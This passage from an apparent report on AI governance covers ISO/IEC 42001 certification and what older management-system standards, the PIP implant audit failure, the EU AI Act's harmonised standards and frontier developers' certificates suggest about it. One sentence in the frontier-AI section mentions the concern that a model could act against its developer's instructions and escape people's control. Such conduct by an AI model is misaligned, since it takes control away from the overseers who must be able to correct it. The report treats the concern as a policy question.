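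Copyright adds to the problem, because people who cannot read the original have to rely on summaries. Tesseract found that these summaries disagree on how many controls some groups in Annex A contain. Some give eight controls for the system life cycle and others give nine, which is correct. The US standards agency NIST has a free guide that matches its own AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract counted 281 references in the guide, none of them to a control in Annex A, and found that it was based on the final draft of the standard. A small organisation could not write a Statement of Applicability from this guide alone.

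Free access probably isn't enough to make a standard popular. Anyone can download IEEE 7000 for free, but far more organisations are known to have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which they have to pay for. Part of the difference is that certificates make adoption visible. But a company can also show a certificate to a customer who asks for one, and IEEE 7000 gives it nothing comparable to show.

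## Judging whether certification changes conduct

The number of certificates issued does not show whether certified organisations treat people any better. To find out, researchers would have to track outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as complaints, accidents or wrongly rejected applicants, before and after certification, and compare them with outcomes at similar uncertified organisations. No published study seems to have done this for ISO/IEC 42001.

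Some research comes close to testing whether certification changes conduct. *CORTEX* cites several empirical papers on the standard, including one on how adopting it can improve an organisation's AI ethics practices, though better practices do not guarantee better outcomes. *TVS Sidekick* describes periodic staff interviews at TVS SCS UK, which are meant to show how the company's AI assistant can support different roles. They can show whether employees find the assistant useful, but not whether the management system has prevented any harm. The studies of the IEEE standards described earlier counted students' ideas or asked designers about the wording, and did not follow a finished system.

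The best available evidence comes from older management system standards: ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment, and OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, on health and safety at work. Certifiers audit these in much the same way as ISO/IEC 42001, and researchers have many years of data on them.

### Selection and effect

Certified organisations can have better results because certification improved them (an effect) or because organisations that were already better were more likely to seek it (selection).

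Suppose 100 warehouses get a safety certificate and 100 similar-sized ones do not.

| | Certified warehouses | Other warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the year before certification | 400 | 600 |
| Injuries two years later | 306 | 540 |
| Change | −23.5% | −10% |

In the later year, the certified warehouses had 234 fewer injuries than the others, a difference of 43%, but they had fewer injuries to begin with. Injuries at the other warehouses also fell by 10%, perhaps because of a new safety law. If injuries at the certified warehouses had fallen by the same percentage without certification, there would have been 360. There were 306, so the estimated effect of certification is 54 fewer injuries, or 15%. The other 180 injuries in the gap are due to selection.

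This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without certification, which nobody can check directly. If both groups would have had 60 fewer injuries, instead of 10% fewer, the estimated effect would be only 10%. And if warehouses tend to seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, some of the improvement is due to the manager.

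A client choosing a warehouse can use the whole 43%, because the client only needs to know that the warehouse is safer, not why. A government that wants to make certification compulsory should look at the 15%. Even 15% could be too high, since warehouses that certify only because they have to may put less work into it.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that safer US workplaces were more likely to get certified to OHSAS 18001, and that certification then reduced injuries further. They combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to BSI, the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

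The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers matched them with workplaces that had been about equally likely to seek it, then compared how injuries and illnesses changed in both groups. They estimate that certification reduced total cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

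BSI, which sells this kind of certification, says the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. That claim is too strong, because matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Employers also record the injuries themselves, so the result would be misleading if certification changed what they wrote down.

Canada has a similar programme, the Certificate of Recognition (COR), for employers that set up a health and safety management system and pass an audit. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in the *Journal of Safety Research*, evaluated it in Ontario by matching 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones, using data from 2009 to 2020. The rate of injuries that led to time off work fell 28% more at the certified firms (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%), and the rate of "high-impact" injuries fell 20% more. The rate of injuries without time off work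 changed equally in both groups.

An employer can keep an injury from counting as lost-time by giving the worker light duties the next day. If certified firms did this more often, their lost-time injury rates would fall even if just as many people got hurt. This practice probably doesn't explain the whole result, since it would also have raised the rate of injuries without lost time.

The effect also varies widely around the average. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect outside construction and a smaller effect in small firms. They warn that selection they could not measure may have influenced even the construction result. McLeod told ConstructConnect that similar evaluations found reductions of about 10% in British Columbia and Alberta and 20% in Saskatchewan. Alberta's version for employers with ten or fewer workers did not reduce lost-time injuries, according to the Institute for Work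 & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*.

IHSA, the association that runs the programme in Ontario, nevertheless advertises certified workplaces there as "proven to be 28% safer" in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard*. The study compared how much one type of injury fell over time, and its result does not apply to certified offices or shops. Most readers would take the advertisement to mean that any certified firm has 28% fewer injuries than an uncertified one.

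Two studies looked at business results as well as safety. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 listed US manufacturers. After certification, the firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger for firms with complex operations in which each step depends closely on the others. But listed manufacturers have money and staff that small companies lack, so the result may not apply to a firm like the recruitment agency.

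*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Selection could partly explain this, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to seek a certificate that big customers ask for. The paper also reports that injury rates fell only slightly and total injury costs did not fall.

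The small effect on injuries is not surprising, since ISO 9001 is about quality. But ISO/IEC 42001 could have a similar limitation. A recruitment agency that mainly wants to fill vacancies faster may well get better at that under ISO/IEC 42001 without making its decisions any fairer.

### Compliance with environmental law

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether ISO 14001 helps factories obey the law. They studied 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules.

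The certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. At least one of these figures looks wrong, because the article also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample. Potoski and Prakash's main estimate of the difference is much larger, about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

The estimates differ because of selection. Facilities that had always obeyed the rules, or never had, were the least likely to seek certification. Those with a mixed record and those that inspectors visited often were the most likely. Potoski and Prakash therefore used a statistical model that first estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, then the effect of certification on compliance. In the model, the certified facilities would have complied considerably less than the others if they had not been certified.

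So most of the 25 days depends on the model being right. One assumption is that a facility's earlier emissions affected its compliance only by making certification more or less likely. Potoski and Prakash defend this by pointing out that US rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not emission levels. Even if the model is right, the estimate's margin of error runs from about four to 52 days a year.

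They suggest that ISO 14001's management system could help managers who break rules out of ignorance, and that its outside audit could discourage those who break them on purpose. But they did not test either explanation, and they lacked data on other voluntary programmes that the facilities may have joined. They also do not claim that the standard would work where the law is weaker. Other studies of ISO 14001 have reached conflicting conclusions.

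In the safety studies, safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, while in this study facilities with mixed records were. Nobody knows which pattern applies to AI, so a buyer should not assume that certified companies were more responsible in the first place.

### Certified on paper

An average effect can combine a large improvement at some firms with none at others. If certification reduces injuries by 20% on average, but half the firms see no reduction, the other half must have reduced injuries by about 40%.

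Researchers call it symbolic adoption when an organisation gets a certificate without really changing how it works. Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested its consequences for ISO 14001. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, they found that the environmental performance of certified firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems did not differ significantly from that of firms that had not adopted the standard.

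The certificate may still have had an effect on such firms that was too small for the study to detect. The firms that put in more work may also have been better managed from the start, so selection can occur among certified firms too. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that a management system helps only if people use it.

At the recruitment agency, symbolic adoption could mean that one employee updates the risk register in the month before each audit and nobody else reads it. A client could check for this by asking for two or three decisions that the agency changed because of an impact assessment, with records dated between audits. An agency that uses its management system should be able to provide some examples.

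### The PIP breast implants

A company can also deceive its auditors. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel named in its approved design. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by 2010, according to FDAnews.

To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country authorises to check products against EU law. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design of the implants. PIP had been using the unauthorised gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

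According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design documents, audit PIP's quality system, including on its premises, and return periodically to check that PIP followed the system. The law also allowed it to make unannounced visits and have tests carried out.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. According to the German court that referred the case, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The French courts, however, found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department on visits from November 2004 onwards.

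In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence said in a notice on justice.fr (2021) that comparing gel purchases with implants made would have revealed the mismatch over several years. Unannounced visits would then have exposed how PIP hid its own gel during the annual audits. Health inspectors found the fraud only in March 2010, more than five years after the audit of November 2004.

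The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held it liable and awarded each claimant €3,000, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.
- In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned this, finding that the company had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it", as Reuters' *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (2015) reports.
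- In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies have no general duty to visit unannounced, examine products or check business records. But if there is evidence that a product may break the rules, they must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.
- In 2018, the Cour de cassation cancelled the 2015 ruling. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, explains that the auditors said they had checked the raw material records, so they should have investigated further.
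- In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both held TÜV Rheinland liable. The Paris court limited this to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.
- In May 2023, the Cour de cassation called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it partly overturned the Aix ruling, which had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

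Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the 2023 rulings as final confirmation of liability, but TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that the dispute went back to an appeal court in Lyon. The Cour de cassation seems to have settled that the auditors should have acted, but not which claimants the company must compensate.

TÜV Rheinland's defence is that PIP deceived it too, which the criminal courts accepted, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test implants. It also argued that matching purchases to products would have been complicated because PIP bought many materials. These are fair points for an auditor with no reason to be suspicious. But although a manufacturer can use up old stock for a time, TÜV Rheinland should at least have asked why PIP had gone a year without buying its main ingredient.

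The European Commission later set benchmarks for unannounced audits by notified bodies, in a recommendation published by Lexaris. In 2026, TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that a planned EU reform would largely abolish these audits for medical devices. The association represents companies that earn money from audits, but the PIP case supports its concern.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors of an AI management system can make the kind of check that would have exposed PIP. The recruitment agency says that a recruiter rereads one in ten rejected CVs. If it rejects 14,000 CVs a year, recruiters should reread 1,400. If the access logs show that they opened only 90, the auditors can tell that the control isn't working, even if they understand little about the model.

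Announced audits are also a weakness in AI certification. PIP had to hide physical gel before each audit, whereas an AI company could switch to a better-tested model for a week and then switch back. An auditor could check for this by comparing the model versions in the logs with the supplier's invoices for the whole year.

The rulings on liability apply less well to ISO/IEC 42001 because it is voluntary, whereas TÜV Rheinland was checking compliance with a law meant to protect patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a certified company called TechMed. A court could not tell from its certificate whether its AI should have scheduled a particular test. A rejected applicant would probably struggle to win a case against the agency's certifier.

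The biggest obstacle to repeating the older studies for AI is measurement. Researchers in those studies had figures from statisticians, insurers and environmental regulators, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often chatbots deceive lonely people or make children dependent on them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a public database of AI incidents and a proposed reporting framework with 29 criteria, but such records include only what someone notices and reports. An applicant rejected by a biased model, for example, usually doesn't know that the model was biased.

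Certification could increase the number of reported errors while reducing the actual number. Suppose an uncertified company's AI makes 100 harmful errors a year and users report 20 of them. After certification, the AI makes 80 harmful errors a year, but users report half of them because the complaints process is better. Reports double from 20 to 40, although harmful errors fall by 20%.

Some ethical harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can test whether a CV model treats men and women alike, as in the earlier example with 2,000 CVs. Evidence on the effects of certification will therefore probably come first for bias and error rates, and much later, if at all, for harms such as humiliation. A good result on bias would not show that certification reduces those other harms.

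The older studies suggest that certification leads to a modest average improvement in what a standard targets, with little or no change at organisations that adopt it symbolically. That is a reasonable first guess for ISO/IEC 42001, but its effect may be smaller. The facilities in the ISO 14001 study already faced inspections and fines, which many users of AI do not. AI systems can also change completely between two audits, while a warehouse's hazards change little from year to year.

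### A study that could settle the question

The most convincing study would decide by lottery who gets certified first. If a government offered to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification and received more applications than it could fund, it could support the lottery winners immediately and have the others wait two years. Well-run organisations would then be about equally common in both groups, so selection could not easily explain a later difference in conduct.

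All the organisations should use AI for the same task, such as screening CVs. An independent team would test each system at the start, after one year and after two, using new CVs each time and without knowing which organisations had won the lottery. It could also submit invented complaints to see whether anyone investigates them. Separate inspectors would visit unannounced to check whether staff use the controls, which would help identify symbolic adoption.

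The team should publish its definition of failure before the study starts. It could, for example, count a system as failing if it shortlists women less than 0.90 times as often as equally qualified men. The final comparison has to include every winner of the lottery, even those that gave up or failed the audit. Otherwise the team would be comparing the most capable winners with all of the losers, which would reintroduce selection bias.

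Such a study would have to be large. If 40% of systems fail the test without certification, researchers would need about 710 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly twice the number of organisations estimated to be certified worldwide in mid-2026. About 165 would be enough to detect a fall to 20%, but a study of that size could easily miss a smaller, still worthwhile improvement.

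A third group could receive the same training and advice but no audit, which would show whether the audit itself adds anything. This matters because the audit distinguishes a certified organisation from one that simply follows the standard. Adding this group would make the study about 50% larger.

A matched comparison like the one for OHSAS 18001 would be cheaper, but researchers would need a reliable list of certified organisations, which public registers do not provide. They should also do a separate analysis of certificates issued before the rules for AI certifiers existed, a period that Tesseract Academy puts at about 19 months. In Ontario, certification had less effect in the programme's early years, so a study that combined early and recent ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could underestimate what certification achieves now.

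## Using standards to comply with the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may persuade a customer, but it has no special legal effect under the EU AI Act. By contrast, a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal duties that standard covers.

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include AI for hiring, such as the recruitment agency's CV-screening model. The main duties fall on the "provider", which in the Act usually means the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, in this case the agency's supplier. The agency is a "deployer" and has fewer duties, although under ISO/IEC 42001 it is also a provider.

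### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. There are five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular legal requirements.
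2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
3. The national members of CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and vote on the text.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each standard to include an "Annex Z", which matches the standard's clauses to the Act and lists any requirements the standard leaves out.

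A supplier that follows a cited standard still has to assess its model before selling it, but it doesn't have to defend its own interpretation of the duties the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the supplier, but would have to show what is wrong. The supplier may instead comply without the standard, but then it has to show that its own methods are good enough.

Harmonised standards benefit providers of biometric systems even more, because providers that apply them in full can assess their own systems. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated to check conformity.

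### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting this requirement. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI in line with its own objectives, such as filling vacancies faster. But under the Act, a provider's system has to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Dhiman adds that the Act regulates AI systems and the companies that sell or use them, and that their duties depend on the product's sale and use, not on how mature a company's management is.

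In ISO/IEC 42001 a risk can be good or bad, while the Commission's request uses the Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the CV model might reject more women but might also cut hiring costs, the supplier could record both possibilities as risks under ISO/IEC 42001, but only the possible harm to the women is a risk under the Act.

The same problem affects other international standards. Under the Commission's standardisation request, CEN and CENELEC may not base harmonised standards on any ISO or IEC text unless its definitions, objectives and obligations are consistent with the Act. This rules out the quickest way to produce European standards, adopting international ones unchanged. EN ISO/IEC 42001, the European edition with the same text, therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

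Testing the product itself doesn't create a presumption of conformity either. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* used Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue to examine software that recognises emotions in faces. The first version lacked the data needed to check whether it worked equally well for different demographic groups. The researchers added suitable data and improved the model until it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, two of its six dimensions. They still concluded that the catalogue could not replace harmonised standards as proof of compliance. The testing helped the system's users more than a presumption would have, but gave the provider less legal certainty.

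### What EN 18286 requires instead

JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. The draft, prEN 18286, came out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's article *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN-CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

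CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called the standard "harmonized" on 30 July and said that it "changes everything". But a provider that followed the standard that day would have had no presumption of conformity until the standard was cited two and a half months later. Even now the presumption has little practical effect, because the duties it covers do not apply until December 2027.

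Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance. In its request, the Commission requires the standard to cover every element of Article 17, so the article shows what a provider has to set up. The table compares three of these elements with their closest counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001.

| Subject | Article 17, which EN 18286 has to cover | ISO/IEC 42001 |
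|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A written strategy for complying with the Act | An AI policy and objectives that the organisation chooses, with a commitment to meet applicable requirements |
| Changes to a system | Procedures for managing modifications to the high-risk system | New risk and impact assessments at planned intervals "or" when someone proposes a significant change |
| Serious incidents | Procedures for reporting them to the authorities | A control on planning how to tell users about incidents, which the organisation can leave out if it justifies this |

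In the earlier example, the agency renegotiated its contract after an unannounced update to the CV model. Article 17 instead requires the supplier to manage such changes. This is more effective because the supplier knows about them first and can test the new version before customers use it.

But EN 18286 is also a standard for organisations. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard fits this rule poorly, although the Act itself requires a quality management system. A supplier could follow EN 18286 carefully and still sell a biased model. The Act's duties on data and accuracy are in other articles, so the supplier needs other standards to gain a presumption of conformity with them.

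According to the summary in the Commission's request, Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. Yet the Commission and CEN-CENELEC treat harmonised standards as able to cover Article 17. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 should therefore check whether the presumption covers Article 17 by reading Article 40 as amended in 2026 and the entry in the Official Journal.

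### The other standards requested

The request covers ten areas. EN 18286 was the first of the standards to be published. As of early December 2026, no standard in the other nine areas is known to have been cited.

| Area | Article | What the standard should help with | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Managing risks throughout the system's life | None known |
| Data | 10 | The quality and governance of data sets | None known |
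| Logging | 12 | Keeping records of what the system does | None known |
| Transparency | 13 | Giving deployers the information they need | None known |
| Human oversight | 14 | Letting people monitor the system and intervene | None known |
| Accuracy | 15 | Choosing, declaring and measuring levels of accuracy | None known |
| Robustness | 15 | Coping with errors and faults | None known |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resisting attacks | None known |
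| Quality management | 17 | Running the provider's quality management system | Yes, EN 18286 in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checking compliance, by the provider or an outside body | None known |

Logging is probably one of the easier areas to standardise, because people can mostly agree on what a good log contains without agreeing on what is fair. Smith wrote in late 2025 that the experts had already agreed on a draft, ISO/IEC 24970, and that voting would start within weeks.

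The standard on data could matter most to rejected applicants, because biased training data is a likely reason for a model to favour men. Until the Commission cites a data standard, the supplier has to work out for itself what Article 10 requires.

The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but the standards may still contain few pass marks. On accuracy, for example, providers must select and declare their own measures and levels, taking the risks into account. If the standard on data treats bias similarly, two suppliers could again choose 0.80 and 0.90 as the lowest acceptable ratio between women's and men's chances. Unlike under ISO/IEC 42001, a regulator could then challenge their choices.

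### The delays and the Digital Omnibus

The standards were supposed to be ready well before the duties applied:

- May 2023: The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline of 30 April 2025.
- September 2024: CEN and CENELEC report significant delays.
- June 2025: The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to postpone the high-risk duties and simplify other parts of the Act.
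- May 2026: The European Parliament and the member states agree on the text.
- 27 July 2026: The Omnibus enters into force, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as the CV model, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law and notes that it also simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

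The work has been delayed partly because it is hard. In its 2025 request, the Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel", and JTC 21 could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

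ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication on the work of JTC 21, reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 to help the committee complete its standards. One allows drafts in this programme to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. This saves months, but it removes the separate final vote, in which national members would normally decide on the text as revised after public comments.

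The postponement makes sense for a small supplier that would otherwise have had to guess what the law required and perhaps rebuild its system once the standards appeared. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider could comply with the Act without them. The delay also leaves job applicants with less protection, because for 16 months longer than planned, suppliers can sell CV-screening models in the EU without meeting the high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

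Companies with experts on JTC 21 had little to lose from slow progress on the standards, which helped to postpone their own duties. The technical difficulties are enough to explain the delay without assuming bad faith. Still, the EU has already moved the deadline once because standards were late, which weakens the incentive to finish the rest. The duties will now apply in December 2027 even if JTC 21 has not finished, unless the EU changes the law again.

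### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable

The Act protects fundamental rights in general terms, so what those rights mean in practice depends partly on the standards. More people outside engineering therefore need to be involved when a committee decides when a person must be able to overrule a machine, or how much worse a CV-screening model may treat women than men, than when it decides the width of a screw thread.

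When the Act was still a proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected much of the real rule-making to take place in private standards bodies, where rights groups have little experience and the European Parliament has no binding veto (*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021).

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group was concerned that nobody has to publish who the members are or whom they represent, that the minutes are secret, and that big technology companies prevail. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

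The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire among JTC 21's experts, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half. Both figures may be right, since the two counts could classify self-employed consultants differently. In a committee of 45 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 people from civil society, public authorities and universities, 60% represent business if the consultants are counted as business, and 55% do not if they are counted as independent.

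Even the Commission cannot settle the matter, because it has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When participants use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

Defenders of the system do not deny that industry has a central role. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how AI products work, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also points to several safeguards:

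- Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
- Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, without drafting or voting.
- The EU pays groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part in standards work. The consumer group ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for all subjects and not only AI.
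- The Commission can refuse to cite a standard.
- The European Parliament and member states can formally object after the citation, although the Commission then decides whether to keep it.
- If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", its own technical rules with the same legal effect.

The Commission's power to refuse standards is probably the best of these safeguards, and the Commission has used it. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, although accepting it would have filled a gap quickly, and it criticised JTC 21's drafts while there was still time to change them. Common specifications are a weaker safeguard, because the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, even though the standards were late.

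None of the safeguards fully resolves the objection about values. The Commission says it checks whether a standard meets the Act's requirements but may not otherwise interfere with the standard's technical content. If the Act does not specify whether a ratio of 0.80 or 0.90 is fair enough, a standard using either could pass that check. The committee would then make the choice or leave it to each provider. Elected lawmakers could set such limits, but they would have to do so for many uses of AI and update the limits as the technology changed.

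The critics have a much stronger case on secrecy. The Commission says it cannot apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to include company experts, but not to withhold the names of their employers. The Commission also says that publishing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. But a list of members and their employers would not reveal any text that the two bodies could sell.

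In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though the Commission can decline to do so.

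### Who can read a harmonised standard

In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards. The Commission had refused a request from two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for four such standards on toy safety and the release of nickel. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

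A rejected applicant who wants to know what the CV model's supplier should have done can therefore ask the Commission for free access to EN 18286, now that it has been cited. However, the Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the right therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, so the public cannot use it to find out who argued for the final rules.

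### Laws that credit ISO/IEC 42001

A 2024 Colorado law gave companies a defence in court based partly on following ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on that provision.

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a narrower defence. It can protect a company that finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a company would have to persuade a court that the standard qualifies. A certificate would help show that the company follows the standard, but the company would still have to prove that it found the violation itself.

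## Applying the standards to frontier AI

The AI Act's high-risk duties suit systems with a known purpose, such as the CV-screening model. They are harder to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can do thousands of different things, some of which its developer discovers only after training. The possible harms are also much larger. Governments worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that it could act against its developer's instructions and people would fail to stop it.

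BS 8611, the IEEE 7000 series and ISO/IEC 42001 were not written mainly with these risks in mind, but several frontier developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

### Which frontier developers are certified

The table covers five large American developers and follows what their own pages list. Other developers may hold certificates too.

| Developer | Date | Certifier named by the company | What the company says is covered |
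|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | November 2024 | None | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | None | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | Its "AI management system", with no list of products or activities |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Mastermind, for the first two products | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot; also Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
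| OpenAI | None listed | – | – |

Google's certification seems to have expanded. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced a certificate for Google Cloud only, but Google Cloud now lists the Gemini app as well. AWS reports that it completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", which means the auditors recorded no nonconformity in the sample they examined.

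Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the hardest case to interpret. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an ANAB-accredited certifier, had issued its certificate, and referred readers to its Trust Center for the document. A support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, mentions the certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date of 21 October 2025 but no scope. A customer who wants to know whether the certificate also covers the training of new models therefore needs its scope statement.

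OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists certificates for information security and privacy but none for ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not list one either. OpenAI may have fewer customers who ask for this certificate, so its absence does not show that OpenAI manages its AI worse than the other four.

The certificates mostly cover what the companies sell. Amazon Bedrock and Azure AI Foundry Models, for example, give customers access to models from several developers. A company can run such a service well and still make poor decisions about whether to train a more dangerous model. Google's list names three products but not Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, although the management system for the Gemini app may cover some of that work.

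Even a certificate with a wide scope would provide little evidence of results. On Google's ISO 9001 certificate, the certifier EY CertifyPoint states that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because auditors see only a sample. Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 also rely on sampling.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on frontier risks

| Concern | What the standard requires | What it leaves to the developer |
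|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Assess risks and impacts; define tests and when to use them, if the developer adopts that control | Which capabilities to test, how hard to try, and whether outsiders repeat the tests |
| Limits on training or release | Set risk criteria, compare each risk with them, and have managers accept what remains | The level of risk at which it stops training or holds back a model |
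| Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy | Assess security risks that affect its AI objectives, and treat them | How strong the protection has to be, and against which attackers |
| Internal use of models | Apply the whole management system to these models, if they are in scope | Whether to include them in the scope |
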